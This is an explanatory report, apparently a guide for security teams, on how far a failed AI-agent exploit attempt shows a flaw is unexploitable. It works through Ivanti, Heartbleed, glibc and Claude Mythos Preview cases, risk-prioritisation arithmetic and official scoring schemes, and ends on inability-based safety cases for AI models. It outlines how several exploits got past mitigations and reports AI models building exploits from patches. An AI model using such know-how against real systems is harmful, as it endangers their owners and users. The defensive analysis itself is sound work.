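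OpenSSL's *CVE-2022-3786 and CVE-2022-3602* (2022) explains why the developers lowered the rating from critical to high on 1 November. Their policy reserves "critical" for flaws such as those likely to allow remote code execution in common situations, and they no longer thought this flaw fit that description. They did not call the flaw unexploitable. Because they distribute OpenSSL as source code, they could not know how every compiler and platform would arrange the stack, so they still urged users to upgrade as soon as possible.

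At the time, OpenSSL knew of no attacks and no working exploit for code execution. The flaw did not become the widespread emergency expected from its first rating, so the downgrade appears to have been justified. This supports the claim that code execution was unlikely in common situations, but it is weaker evidence about unusual builds, because attackers may have had easier targets.

The same release fixed a related flaw, CVE-2022-3786, which the developers had never rated as critical. An attacker could choose how much memory to overwrite but not what to write, and OpenSSL did not expect code execution on any platform. This limit is a reason to expect a barrier to code execution in every build. Such reasoning still needs careful checking, since Ivanti, a maker of network software, wrongly dismissed an overflow in 2025 because attackers could use only a few characters.

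### What to record about a blocked attempt

A report should record which mitigation stopped the attempt and how the team determined this. If the exploit works with that mitigation off and fails with it on, over several runs, the team has good evidence that the mitigation stopped it. The report should also record what the agent had gained before it was stopped, since an attacker might be able to use another flaw to complete the exploit.

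The team then needs to check whether the mitigation is present and working in every deployment. Carlini and colleagues describe a stack overflow in the operating system FreeBSD that looked unexploitable in the source code because of stack canaries. But FreeBSD's compiler setting adds canaries only to functions that contain character arrays, and this buffer held integers, so the function had no canary. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that gave complete control of the server.

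A mitigation can also be switched on and achieve little. KASLR is active on Pixel phones, but Google Project Zero found that the kernel's data is also accessible at an address that stays the same after every reboot. Some other phones, such as the Samsung S25, load the kernel at a random physical address, which makes the attack harder but does not rule it out. Pixel phones since the Pixel 8 have hardware that can detect many memory errors, but it protects only users who turn on Advanced Protection mode. A team should therefore test the configuration its users run, ideally for every release.

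Finally, the report should state whether anyone knows a bypass, what access it requires and when the team last checked. For the Dolby flaw in January 2026, the team would record that on Macs and iPhones a bounds check prevents the write, and that Google Project Zero knew of no bypass. For the Pixel 9, it would record that random memory layout makes an attempt fail 15 times out of 16, and that an attacker can keep trying.

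## What has happened to flaws that experts judged unexploitable?

Experts also judge flaws unexploitable, often after studying them for longer than an automated tool runs. Some of these judgments later proved wrong. In one of the best-documented cases, the experts relied on a limit that seemed to prevent exploitation.

### The Ivanti overflow

Ivanti Connect Secure is a VPN appliance, a device through which employees connect to a company's network from outside. Its web server copied part of each incoming request into a space of 50 characters without checking the length, so anyone who could reach the device could overwrite the memory beyond that space, but only with digits and full stops. watchTowr's *Is The Sofistication In The Room With Us?* quotes Ivanti as saying that it had evaluated the flaw and found it "not to be exploitable as remote code execution". Ivanti had also decided that the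 flaw did not meet its requirements for denial of service (an attack that puts a system out of action).

Ivanti fixed the code anyway, as an ordinary product bug, in a release dated 11 February 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Chinese APT Pounces on Misdiagnosed RCE in Ivanti VPN Appliances*, Mandiant found that from mid-March a group with suspected links to China used the flaw, now called CVE-2025-22457, to install backdoors. Mandiant thinks the group probably studied the February patch and worked out how to run code on older versions. Ivanti published a security advisory on 3 April, 51 days after the patch. The flaw has a severity score of 9 out of 10.

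The February release protected customers who had installed it. As watchTowr points out, others may have delayed because they believed it fixed nothing critical. Two other Ivanti products shared the flaw and had no patch when the advisory came out.

The security company Rapid7 then wrote its own exploit. Getting from the first crash to running code on the appliance took about four working days, which is little effort for an attack on a device that protects a company's whole network. Rapid7's researchers did have an easier task than Ivanti's assessors, because they already knew that an exploit existed and watchTowr had published the location of the flaw.

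The character limit blocked the most obvious attack, overwriting the return address. The attacker could write only the bytes for digits and full stops, and Rapid7 confirmed that the server normally had nothing in memory at any address made up of those bytes.

But the overflow also reached a pointer to the program's record of the current request, which the program used before it returned. An attacker could use a different feature, which didn't restrict characters in this way, to send the server so much data that some of it landed at an address the permitted characters could express. With the pointer set to that address, the program treated the attacker's data as its record. To rule out code execution, an assessor would have had to consider everything else an attacker could send and everything the program did before returning.

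Random memory layout did not stop the attack either. The exploit had to guess an address with 512 possible values, and the web server restarted after each wrong guess. Rapid7's demonstration succeeded on the 35th attempt. In its logs the restarts were about a minute apart, so 512 attempts would take eight to nine hours. A team that ran this working exploit 100 times would still have had about an 82% chance of recording only failures.

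### Heartbleed and the public challenge

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL that let anyone read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory with each request. People worried most that a thief could steal the server's private key and use it to impersonate the site. In April 2014, Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, tried to extract a key from its own software, failed, and reached the wrong verdict about whether it could be done.

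Pen Test Partners' *Security vs the community* quotes Cloudflare's caveat that its result was "not the same as saying it is impossible". But Cloudflare also argued that stealing a key "may in fact be impossible", based on the data structures in OpenSSL and its own modified version of the web server NGINX. On the mailing list Full Disclosure, one subscriber recommended Cloudflare's article as an explanation of why key theft was very unlikely. Another replied by quoting the words "modified version of NGINX that we use". Cloudflare had tested one setup, and readers were already applying the result to others.

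Cloudflare then set up a vulnerable server and invited the public to steal its key. The software engineer Fedor Indutny and Ilkka Mattila, of the Finnish cybersecurity centre NCSC-FI, solved the challenge about nine hours after Cloudflare published it. Sullivan reports in *The Results of the CloudFlare Challenge* that Indutny sent at least 2.5 million requests and Mattila around 100,000. Two more people had succeeded by the next day. Cloudflare advised everyone affected to replace their keys, and its *Answering the Critical Question* (2014) now opens by admitting that the company was wrong.

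The number of requests may have mattered a great deal. Suppose one response in 100,000 reveals enough for an attacker to work out the key. Someone who sends 10,000 requests has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. By the rule of three, it would take about 300,000 failures to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000.

The winners also used different methods. Cloudflare's *The Heartbleed Aftermath* explains that most of them searched the leaked memory for either of two large prime numbers that would let anyone calculate the key. Rubin Xu, a PhD student at Cambridge, gave up on finding a whole prime and instead used a mathematical technique called Coppersmith's attack. An argument that a key cannot leak therefore has to cover every piece of data from which someone could reconstruct it.

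Cloudflare was wrong, but to its credit it published a provisional verdict with its reasons, asked others to disprove it, and changed its advice the same day. Ivanti's verdict became public only after attackers had disproved it.

### One byte in glibc

Another dispute in 2014 concerned a flaw in glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. The flaw let an attacker write a single zero byte past the end of a buffer, and some people doubted that this could be exploited. Chris Evans of Google Project Zero settled the question in *The poisoned NUL byte, 2014 edition*, a post describing a working exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine.

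The exploit used the stray zero to damage glibc's records of free memory, then used that damage to create larger errors. It attacked pkexec, a program that runs with administrator privileges, on a 32-bit version of Fedora Linux. This target was favourable partly because a 32-bit system has fewer possible addresses to guess. The exploit also relied on a memory leak in pkexec. A leak normally just wastes memory, but this one let the attacker fill memory with chosen data, much as in the Ivanti attack.

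Evans acknowledged that the attacker had poor control over almost every part of the process. He argued that people should spend less time debating whether such bugs are exploitable and more time shipping fixes. This makes sense when a fix takes little work, as a one-line change often does. It is less helpful to a company that has to choose among a thousand patches, each of which needs testing and may interrupt a service.

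### Verdicts that a model overturned

More recently, Lee and another expert dismissed a plan for exploiting CVE-2023-6702, a flaw in V8, as too complex, but the AI model Claude Mythos Preview then carried it out. The two had been wrong about one method of exploiting the flaw, which experts already knew to be exploitable. *From the Vulnerability to the Victory*, a 2024 conference talk, describes a working exploit that had won a reward in v8CTF, Google's programme for V8 exploits.

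The method could still matter to an attacker. Cheng and colleagues call the public exploits probabilistic and note that an attacker may get only one attempt, which makes reliability valuable. The conference talk reports a success rate of nearly 100% for its own exploit, so it is unclear how much Mythos Preview improved on the public exploits.

According to the talk, the flaw may also once have been infeasible to exploit. It became exploitable after V8's developers introduced pointer compression, which stores memory addresses in a shorter form. An expert who had judged the same coding error harmless in an older version might have been right at the time.

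According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, Lee said that human researchers had failed for over a year to reproduce CVE-2024-0519, another V8 flaw, before Mythos Preview succeeded. Lee's own description, reposted in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41417* (2026), says that attackers had already used the flaw, but that no public report or working proof of vulnerability existed. The flaw was therefore exploitable throughout those failed attempts, and a company that had taken them as evidence of safety would have been wrong.

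Mythos Preview itself never achieved code execution. In its three standard runs, it reached the faulty code but did not trigger the flaw, according to the ExploitBench leaderboard in Lee and Brumley's *Real exploitation is a ladder*. In the runs with nudges, it built primitives inside V8's sandbox at least once.

In a third example, Brumley, writing for the security company Bugcrowd, credits Mythos Preview with the first exploit for CVE-2024-7965 on x86-64, the usual type of processor in PCs and servers. The people who reported the flaw had not managed to exploit it on x86-64. The leaderboard shows that the model used the flaw to get past V8's sandbox but did not achieve code execution, so "exploit" here means less than full control.

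### What the successful side had

The people who overturned these verdicts had several advantages over a typical assessor, most obviously time. The group that attacked Ivanti's customers had about a month between the patch and the first known attack. A vendor has the source code and can question the developers, but its engineers have many other reports to assess. According to Rapid7, state-sponsored groups have the time and expertise to develop complex exploits against important products, while vendors often have fewer resources for judging a bug's impact.

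Experience with the product saves some of that time. Rapid7 knew from earlier work on Ivanti's appliance that its random memory layout had only 512 possibilities. Mandiant had seen the group behind the Ivanti attacks exploit previously unknown flaws in another company's network devices since 2023.

A patch helps even more, because it narrows the search to the code that changed. Ivanti's February release did little to narrow it, since the company had also switched on mitigations that altered thousands of functions. watchTowr still found the relevant function quickly, but it had the advisory's description of the flaw, which the attackers probably lacked.

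AI models now make patches more useful to attackers. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit after disclosure. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model built working code-execution exploits on its own for the flaws fixed by 8 of them. Anthropic notes that real attackers must also find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But a vendor that patches a flaw it believes is harmless can no longer assume that few people could work out an exploit from the patch.

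Attackers can also choose their target. A vendor that calls a flaw unexploitable is claiming that it can't be exploited in any version or configuration that customers run, whereas an attacker needs only one that works. Attackers exploited the Ivanti flaw on version 22.7R2.5 and earlier, and on an older product line that had stopped receiving updates at the end of 2024. Evans could pick a 32-bit system and a program with a convenient memory leak.

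Finally, a single success is enough to show that a flaw is exploitable. If 300 people each have an independent 1% chance of exploiting a flaw, there is a 95% chance that at least one will succeed. Cloudflare drew a similar lesson from its challenge, and Silicon UK's *Private Keys Can Be Pilfered With Heartbleed Exploits* quotes the company's reminder "not to underestimate the power of the crowd".

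A company can recreate some of these advantages by paying outsiders for a successful exploit, giving them the patch and letting them choose the configuration. If many skilled people try under those conditions and all fail, their failure is much better evidence than one engineer's opinion.

### Why famous reversals can mislead

These cases show that experts sometimes call exploitable flaws unexploitable. The rate of such errors can't be inferred from them, because people usually write about a verdict only when it turns out to be wrong. OpenSSL's downgrade of its 2022 flaw is an exception, but it is well known mainly because the developers had first announced the flaw as critical.

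Suppose vendors judge 1,000 flaws unexploitable and are wrong about 50 of them. Attackers and researchers examine a random tenth of the 1,000, find the five mistakes among them, and publish only those. In the published cases, all five verdicts are wrong, although 95% of the vendors' verdicts were right. Dividing the five published mistakes by all 1,000 verdicts gives an error rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the true 5%.

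Attackers and researchers also don't choose flaws at random. Attackers concentrate on products like Ivanti's, which can be reached from the internet and give access to a company's network. Lee and Brumley took ExploitBench's flaws from a list of V8 bugs that people were known to have exploited, and left out those that needed other software to trigger. Since every flaw on that list is exploitable, a verdict of "not exploitable" would always be wrong, so the benchmark cannot measure how often such verdicts are right in general.

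Many verdicts also never enter a public record. Ivanti published no security advisory for its February fix, so a researcher counting vendors' dismissals at that time would have missed it. To measure an error rate, a researcher has to start with a complete list of flaws, all labelled in the same way, and then investigate each one without knowing which labels are wrong.

### A thousand low-risk kernel bugs

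*SyzScope* (Zou and colleagues, 2022) examined a similar group of flaws, more than a thousand Linux kernel bugs that Google's automated testing system syzbot had found and that appeared to be low-risk. It found that 183 of them, more than 15%, could have high-risk effects, such as letting an attacker write to memory of their choice or control what the kernel runs next.

The low-risk labels were based on each bug's first symptom. A detector might report that the kernel had read memory it had already released, and stop there. SyzScope let the kernel continue past the first error and tried related inputs. It also used symbolic execution, which works out which values would send a program down a particular path. In many cases, a read that looked harmless led to a dangerous write soon after.

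The 15% figure is a minimum for these bugs, because SyzScope could miss dangerous effects. But a high-risk effect is not a working exploit, and some of the 183 bugs may never lead to one. The study also tested labels based on symptoms, not experts' considered judgements, and experts would probably have caught some of the mistakes. It is therefore better evidence against dismissing a bug because of its first crash than against trusting a careful analysis.

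A team with similar kernel bugs labelled low-risk could use 15% as a rough prior probability that a bug has a high-risk effect. If a tool that detects half of such effects then finds none, the probability only falls to about 8%.

### Microsoft's Exploitability Index

Since October 2008, Microsoft has published the Exploitability Index, a large set of expert forecasts that rate how likely each newly patched flaw is to be exploited. The current ratings include "exploitation more likely", "exploitation less likely" and "exploitation unlikely". Microsoft assigns them when it releases the patch, before anyone knows the outcome, which avoids part of the selection problem.

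In its Security Intelligence Report for the first half of 2009, Microsoft checked the 41 flaws it had given its highest rating. Of these, 11 (27%) were exploited within 30 days of the patch. Microsoft attributed the many false alarms to deliberate caution.

If most of the flaws that Microsoft considered easiest to exploit went unexploited for a month, then a month without an exploit is weak evidence that a lower-rated flaw is hard to exploit. If each exploitable flaw has a 27% chance of being exploited in that time, a month without an exploit lowers a 30% probability that a flaw is exploitable to only about 24%. A failed attempt by a tool with a sensitivity of 27% would lower it by the same amount.

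Attackers sometimes exploit flaws rated as less likely to be exploited. Microsoft rated CVE-2025-24054, a Windows flaw that can leak a user's password hash, as "exploitation less likely" when it released the patch on 11 March 2025. The security company Check Point observed attacks using the flaw from 19 March.

One such case does not show that the rating was unreasonable, because "less likely" still allows for some attacks. If Microsoft gave 1,000 flaws a 2% chance each, it would expect about 20 of them to be exploited. Judging the lower ratings would require following all the flaws that received them, for much longer than 30 days, and comparing the share exploited with the share for flaws rated "more likely". Even then, the count would leave out attacks that nobody noticed, and it would measure how many of the flaws attackers exploited, not how many they could have exploited.

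A security team can estimate how many of its own verdicts were wrong by retesting a random sample of the flaws it closed as unexploitable a year or two ago, using the best current tool and an experienced person. If the retest exploits none of 60 flaws, then by the rule of three, at most about 5% of the team's verdicts could be overturned this way. That figure leaves out exploitable flaws that the retest would also miss, so the team also needs to include positive controls, which are flaws already known to be exploitable. If the retest exploits only half of the controls, the limit on wrong verdicts rises to about 10%.

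## How should a failed attempt change the order of fixes?

A security team with more findings than it can handle has to decide what to fix this week and what can wait for a routine update. The probability that a flaw is exploitable is only one part of that decision. Leaving a flaw unfixed for some period has an expected loss, which is the product of three numbers:

expected loss = probability that the flaw is exploitable × probability that someone attacks it in the period, if it is exploitable × damage

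The team compares the expected damage from delaying the fix with the drawbacks of fixing the flaw now, such as extra work for engineers, rushed testing and an interrupted service. A failed exploit attempt lowers the estimated chance that the flaw is exploitable. It may also slightly lower the chance that attackers would exploit it if they could, because a flaw that resists a good tool is probably harder for attackers too. It does not change the damage a successful attack would do.

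### A queue of two flaws

Suppose an agent exploited flaw A, in an internal tool where a successful attack would do 1 unit of damage, but failed to exploit flaw B, in an internet-facing system where a successful attack would do 20 units. If the agent misses about a third of exploitable flaws, its one failure lowers the probability that B is exploitable from 30% to 13%. If attackers are equally likely to go after either flaw, the team can compare them by multiplying the probability that each is exploitable by the damage. A scores 1 × 1 = 1 and B scores 0.13 × 20 = 2.6, so the team should fix B first, even though the agent failed to exploit it.

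The failure did make B less urgent, since its score before the attempt was 6. Whether that changes the order depends on the damage an attack on B would cause:

| Damage from B | B's score before the attempt | B's score after the failure | Fix first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.26 | A, before and after |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.65 | B before, A after |
| 20 | 6 | 2.6 | B, before and after |

With these probabilities, the failure reverses the order only if an attack on B would do between about 3.3 and 7.7 times as much damage as an attack on A. At 20 times the damage, B stays first even after a failure, and a success would only raise its score, so the team had no reason to wait for the attempt before starting on B.

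The time each fix takes also matters. If fixing A takes one day and fixing B takes four, the team should compare how much expected loss each fix removes per day of work. Before the attempt, B came first, with 6 / 4 = 1.5 per day against 1 for A. After the failure, B's figure falls to 2.6 / 4 = 0.65, so A comes first, even though an attack on B would still cause a loss of 20 units.

A team that discards every finding the tool fails to exploit effectively sets B's probability to zero. Czarniak recommends this for AI-generated findings in a company's own code. But for known flaws in commercial software, the same guide includes a sample risk score that would keep B at the top. The score weights the flaw's technical severity at 20%, the system's exposure and sensitivity at 40%, and the threat at 40%. If both flaws have a severity of 9 out of 10, B scores 68 even with the lowest threat rating,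 which is for a theoretical and highly complex exploit. A scores only 58, despite the higher threat rating for a flaw with a working exploit, because it sits on an internal system without sensitive data.

This formula has the opposite weakness because it adds its parts instead of multiplying them. A flaw that nobody could exploit would still score 68 on B's server, although its expected loss is zero.

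### Why failures should count

Teams often can't keep up even with the flaws that attackers are already using. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists these in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. Paubox reports that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the list, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to fix one was 43 days.

When capacity is this limited, fixing the flaws the agent exploited first can help a great deal. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 flaws are exploitable and the agent exploits 150 of them. A team that can fix 150 flaws a month and picks them at random will fix about 45 exploitable ones in the first month. If it starts with the agent's successes, it will fix 150. That leaves 150 exploitable flaws unfixed, compared with about 255 under random selection.

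Attackers also use only a small share of published flaws. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) examined 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, of which attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%). Across all flaws, the number newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number of CVEs published, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Published CVEs had grown by 45% in six months, and flaws newly known to be exploited by 10%.

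The 1.3% is a minimum, because some attacks go unnoticed and many of these flaws had been public for only a few months. Attackers also keep using old flaws. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) mentions evidence of about 12,000 flaws exploited every month. Garrity counted only 495 newly exploited flaws in six months, so most of the 12,000 had presumably been exploited before.

These rates already include the chance that a flaw is exploitable, so they have to be divided by that chance before they go into the formula. If 30% of flaws are exploitable and attackers exploit 1.3% of all flaws, they exploit about 4.3% of the exploitable ones. For a flaw that is 13% likely to be exploitable after a failed attempt, the chance of attack is 0.13 × 4.3%, or about 0.56%. Multiplying 13% by 1.3% would adjust for unexploitable flaws twice and give less than a third of the correct risk.

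If an attack would cost a team $1 million, the failed attempt lowers the expected loss from $13,000 to about $5,600. An emergency fix costing an extra $10,000 would have been worth the money without the failed attempt, but now the team could reasonably leave the flaw for the next routine update.

An average rate is only a starting point for assessing a particular system. A flaw counts as exploited if attackers used it anywhere, so the chance that they use it against one company is usually lower. But some products attract far more attacks than others. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that 163 of the newly exploited flaws were in content management systems, which run websites, and 68 were in network edge devices such as firewalls. The Ivanti appliance, whose maker wrongly judged its flaw unexploitable, was a network edge device.

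### Why a long delay is risky

Attackers who use a flaw often start early. Czarniak cites Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* report, in which attacks began, on average, seven days before a patch existed. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its confirmed exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

These figures differ partly because Mandiant counts from the patch and reports a mean, which a few very early attacks can pull down. Both cover only exploited flaws, so they do not show that a typical flaw has become more likely to be attacked. In Garrity's data, about 200 flaws were known to be exploited within 31 days of publication, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%.

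Rapid7 (2026) reports that, among newly disclosed flaws with severity scores of 7 or more, the number with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. An average over all flaws may therefore understate the risk for flaws like B, where a successful attack would be very damaging.

A failed attempt can justify a short delay more easily than a long one. In Garrity's 2026 data, a fix that arrived 80 days after publication would have been too late for half of the flaws. For the 23.4% exploited by the day of publication, even an immediate fix would have been too late to prevent the first attacks, but it could still have protected companies that attackers had not yet reached.

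The lack of a public exploit also offers limited reassurance. VulnCheck (2026) reports that about a third of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so criminals had exploits that an ordinary defender could not have downloaded or bought.

### Severity scores and predictions

The results of FORGE, Shaikh's system, suggest that a low severity score or a low predicted chance of attack gives a team little reason to feel safer about a failed attempt, because neither score does much to predict whether a tool can exploit a flaw. FORGE succeeded on about 68% of flaws at every level of severity. It succeeded on 68.6% of the flaws with the lowest predicted chance of attack and 62.5% of those with the highest, but the highest group contained only about 32 flaws, so that difference could easily be chance.

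However, the experiment could hardly have found a strong relationship, because nearly all of FORGE's failures occurred while building a test application, leaving almost no failed attacks for a score to predict. The flat 68% therefore mostly shows that severity and predicted attacks do not affect how easily FORGE can build an application. FORGE also counted 81 flaws as successes even though it had only triggered them, without gaining anything from them. As Shaikh acknowledges, the flaws all came from one collection and may have been unusually similar.

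The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will attack a flaw within 30 days. A flaw in an obscure program may be easy to exploit and still attract no attackers. A low EPSS score is a reason to expect fewer attacks, but it does not make a failed attempt stronger evidence that the flaw is unexploitable.

FORGE's results give a reason to be careful with old predictions. If AI makes exploits cheap, attackers may start using flaws that were previously not worth the effort. FORGE's attempts already cost only $1.50 per flaw, although they ran against applications designed to be attacked.

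### What official schemes do with a failed attempt

None of the main public schemes for deciding what to fix lists a team's own failed exploitation attempt as enough reason to lower a vulnerability's priority, though one leaves some room for it.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree. In CISA's (2022) version, an analyst answers a few questions about a flaw to reach one of four decisions, from "Track" (fix it on the normal schedule) to "Act" (fix it as soon as possible). The question about exploitation has three answers: "none", "public PoC" (a public proof of concept) and "active". CISA states that the answer describes the present and does not measure how feasible an exploit would be to develop. CISA tells analysts to record the date because the answer can change.

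CERT/CC, the coordination centre that maintains the general version of SSVC, allows the answer "none" if adequate searches find no exploit code or attacks. CERT/CC's *Gathering Information About Exploitation* recommends repeating these searches often, perhaps daily. A team's private attempt does not change this answer, whether it fails or succeeds. According to CERT/CC's *Exploitation*, an earlier version counted privately attested evidence of exploitation towards the middle answer, but the current one requires a public proof of concept or a well-known method.

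A failed attempt could have more effect on the answer to another SSVC question, which is whether an attacker could reliably automate every step from finding targets to exploiting them. An analyst may answer "no" if default defences, such as random memory layout, would frustrate the exploit. For a flaw that has no public exploit but would give an attacker total control of an essential system, that answer lowers CISA's decision from "Attend", which means fixing it sooner than usual, to "Track*", which means the normal schedule with closer monitoring.

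A log showing that random memory layout defeated the agent could support a "no" on automation, but the failure alone would not be enough. The analyst has to check at each step whether another common unpatched flaw would remove the barrier. CISA adds that "no" means only that the analyst can't currently describe a plausible way to automate the attack, not that automation is impossible.

Under SSVC, an unreliable exploit also counts as less serious only if the attacker cannot reasonably make enough attempts to gain total control. The Ivanti exploit would not count as less serious, because it could guess again each time the server restarted.

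The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 has a measure called exploit maturity, which can lower the score if there is no sign that anyone has an exploit. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the official specification, defaults to the worst case. Under the rules quoted in Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, the documentation of a software library, a team without reliable information about threats scores the flaw as though attackers were already using it. To choose the lowest setting, "Unreported", the team must know of no public exploit code and no reported attempts to exploit the flaw. The team's own failed attempt satisfies neither condition, so the team still has to check what others have done.

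EPSS calculates its scores centrally from information such as a flaw's age, type and vendor, and whether exploit code exists. A team cannot add its own failed attempt to that calculation, but it can adjust the published score for its own use. If the failure lowered the probability that a flaw is exploitable from 30% to 13%, reducing an EPSS score of 10% in the same proportion would give about 4.3%. This assumes that the original score did not already reflect how hard the flaw is to exploit.

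CISA's KEV catalogue depends on evidence of attacks, so a failed attempt cannot remove a flaw from it. A failure also shouldn't reassure a team much about a listed flaw, since someone has already exploited it. If the team thought its own installation had a 90% chance of being exploitable, a failure by a model that misses a third of exploitable flaws would lower that only to about 75%. A flaw's absence from the list is weaker evidence than its presence. Garrity reports that VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the newly exploited flaws against its decoy systems, but CISA had listed only 12 of those.

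US federal agencies have new deadlines for fixing flaws. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive issued on 10 June, bases them on four questions:

- Is the affected system publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

The shortest deadline is three days, and the least urgent flaws can wait until the next system upgrade. According to Paubox, CISA analysed one large agency and found that 1% of its flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for an upgrade. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* explains that, for the most serious flaws, an agency must also check whether attackers have already broken in, because a patch rarely removes an intruder. The deadlines become binding on 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive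 was issued.

None of the four questions is about failed attempts. A failed attempt could help answer the one about automation, but CISA says it publishes that answer itself for every CVE. Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* found such answers for only 45.8% of CVEs, which would leave agencies to judge the rest. VulnCheck sells a service that fills this gap, so it has an interest in pointing it out. An agency that uses a failed attempt in its own judgement should meet the same standard as an SSVC analyst and identify the step that an attacker could not automate.

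CISA's *VEX Status Justification* (2022) lists five standard reasons a supplier can give customers for saying that a product is unaffected, and a failed attempt to exploit the vulnerability is not one of them.

### Reorder the fixes, but keep the finding open

A practical rule is to first sort flaws into bands by exposure, likely damage and evidence of attacks. The results of the exploit attempts then determine the order within each band. Flaws the tool exploited come first, then those it triggered but did not exploit, then those on which it made no progress.

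The bands should not be too wide. If a flaw that the tool failed to exploit still has a 13% chance of being exploitable, a flaw the tool did exploit should be fixed first unless the first flaw would do more than about 7.7 times as much damage. If the fixes take similar amounts of work, the rule works as long as the worst flaw in a band would do less than about 7.7 times the damage of the mildest. With a weaker tool, whose failure leaves a 25% chance, the limit is four times. A team that doesn't know how often its tool misses exploitable flaws should use narrow bands.

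After a failed attempt, the team should move the flaw into a lower band or close the finding only if it has a separate reason that someone can check, such as proof that the product never runs the vulnerable code. Elastic says that reproducing a flaw turns an ambiguous judgement into "a concrete yes-or-no answer", but a person still makes its final decision on every report. That person needs to know what the tool tried before treating a "no" as final.

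The record should therefore say "not exploited" instead of "not exploitable", and name the model, budget and setting. An entry for an imaginary flaw might read:

> We had not exploited this flaw as of 1 September 2026. An agent using a model released on 1 August 2026 made three two-hour attempts against version 4.2 in our production configuration, with all defences on. The goal was code execution by an anonymous visitor. The agent triggered the flaw but gained nothing further. The same procedure exploited 7 of 10 known flaws. A retest is due by mid-October 2026.

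The retest date depends on how soon attackers will have better models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough way to estimate this. Their developers cannot withdraw them or monitor their use, and users can often remove their safeguards. The best closed models are more capable, but people can use them only through the developer's service. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag between the two at four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

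AISI compared models on 70 short security tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer tests.

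Attackers who rely on open-weight models may have a model similar to the best closed model about four months after the closed model's release, and a better one after that. A team that tests a flaw with a closed model that is already three months old may therefore have only about a month before its result is out of date.

The team also needs time to act on what the retest finds. If a fix takes 43 days, the median that Paubox reports for known exploited flaws, the retest should happen about 11 weeks after the model's release, which gives the mid-October date in the imaginary entry. The ExploitGym results also support a short interval, since within four months a later model succeeded in many of the cases where Claude Mythos Preview had failed.

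The lag is only a rough guide. AISI did not measure how well the models exploit reported flaws, and it warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large recent gains of closed ones. It also did little to optimize the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. Attackers may compensate for a weaker model by making more attempts. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, so the same money would pay for about two and a half times as many attempts with GLM-5.2.

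Some attackers can already use the best closed models or have skills that no model has. For an internet-facing system where an attack would be very damaging, the team should retest as soon as a clearly stronger model is available.

Other events should also prompt a retest before the planned date:

- The supplier publishes a patch.
- Someone publishes a new technique or a way around the mitigation that stopped the agent.
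- The team finds another flaw that supplies what the failed exploit lacked, such as a leaked memory address.
- The product becomes reachable from the internet, or an update changes its defences.

If attackers start using the flaw, the team should move it to a higher band without waiting for a retest. Otherwise, it can start by retesting the flaws for which a successful exploit would change the order of fixes. If a fix is ready and takes less work than another attempt, the team should install it instead.

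## Can failed tests show that an AI model lacks a capability?

When an AI agent fails to exploit a flaw, a security team may take the failure as evidence that the flaw is not exploitable, but the model's developer may take it as evidence that the model lacks the capability. Developers test new models to see whether they could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and they may cite a model's failure at the test tasks as evidence that it could not.

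The calculation works the same way as for a flaw. The prior is the probability that the model has the capability, and the sensitivity is the probability that the tests would reveal the capability if the model has it.

The same failed run cannot fully support both the conclusion that the model is weak and the conclusion that the flaw is unexploitable. If the model is weak, that explains the failure, and the flaw may well be exploitable. If nobody could exploit the flaw, the failure is no evidence that the model is weak. A team testing flaws therefore needs a tool it knows is capable, and a developer testing a model needs tasks it knows are possible.

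### The inability argument

In some industries, a company has to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case for an AI model using an inability argument, which is an argument that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

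Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked this out in detail for cyberattacks. Some of them were at the UK's AISI, which was then called the AI Safety Institute. Their argument has five steps:

1. The developer lists the ways the model could cause harm, each with a type of attacker, a type of attack and a target. One example is a person without security expertise who uses the model to exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer must cover at least the easiest attacks, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.
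2. The developer chooses test tasks that stand in for each attack, such as hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden string. It also sets the score that would correspond to a more skilled attacker.
3. The model attempts the tasks and scores below that level.
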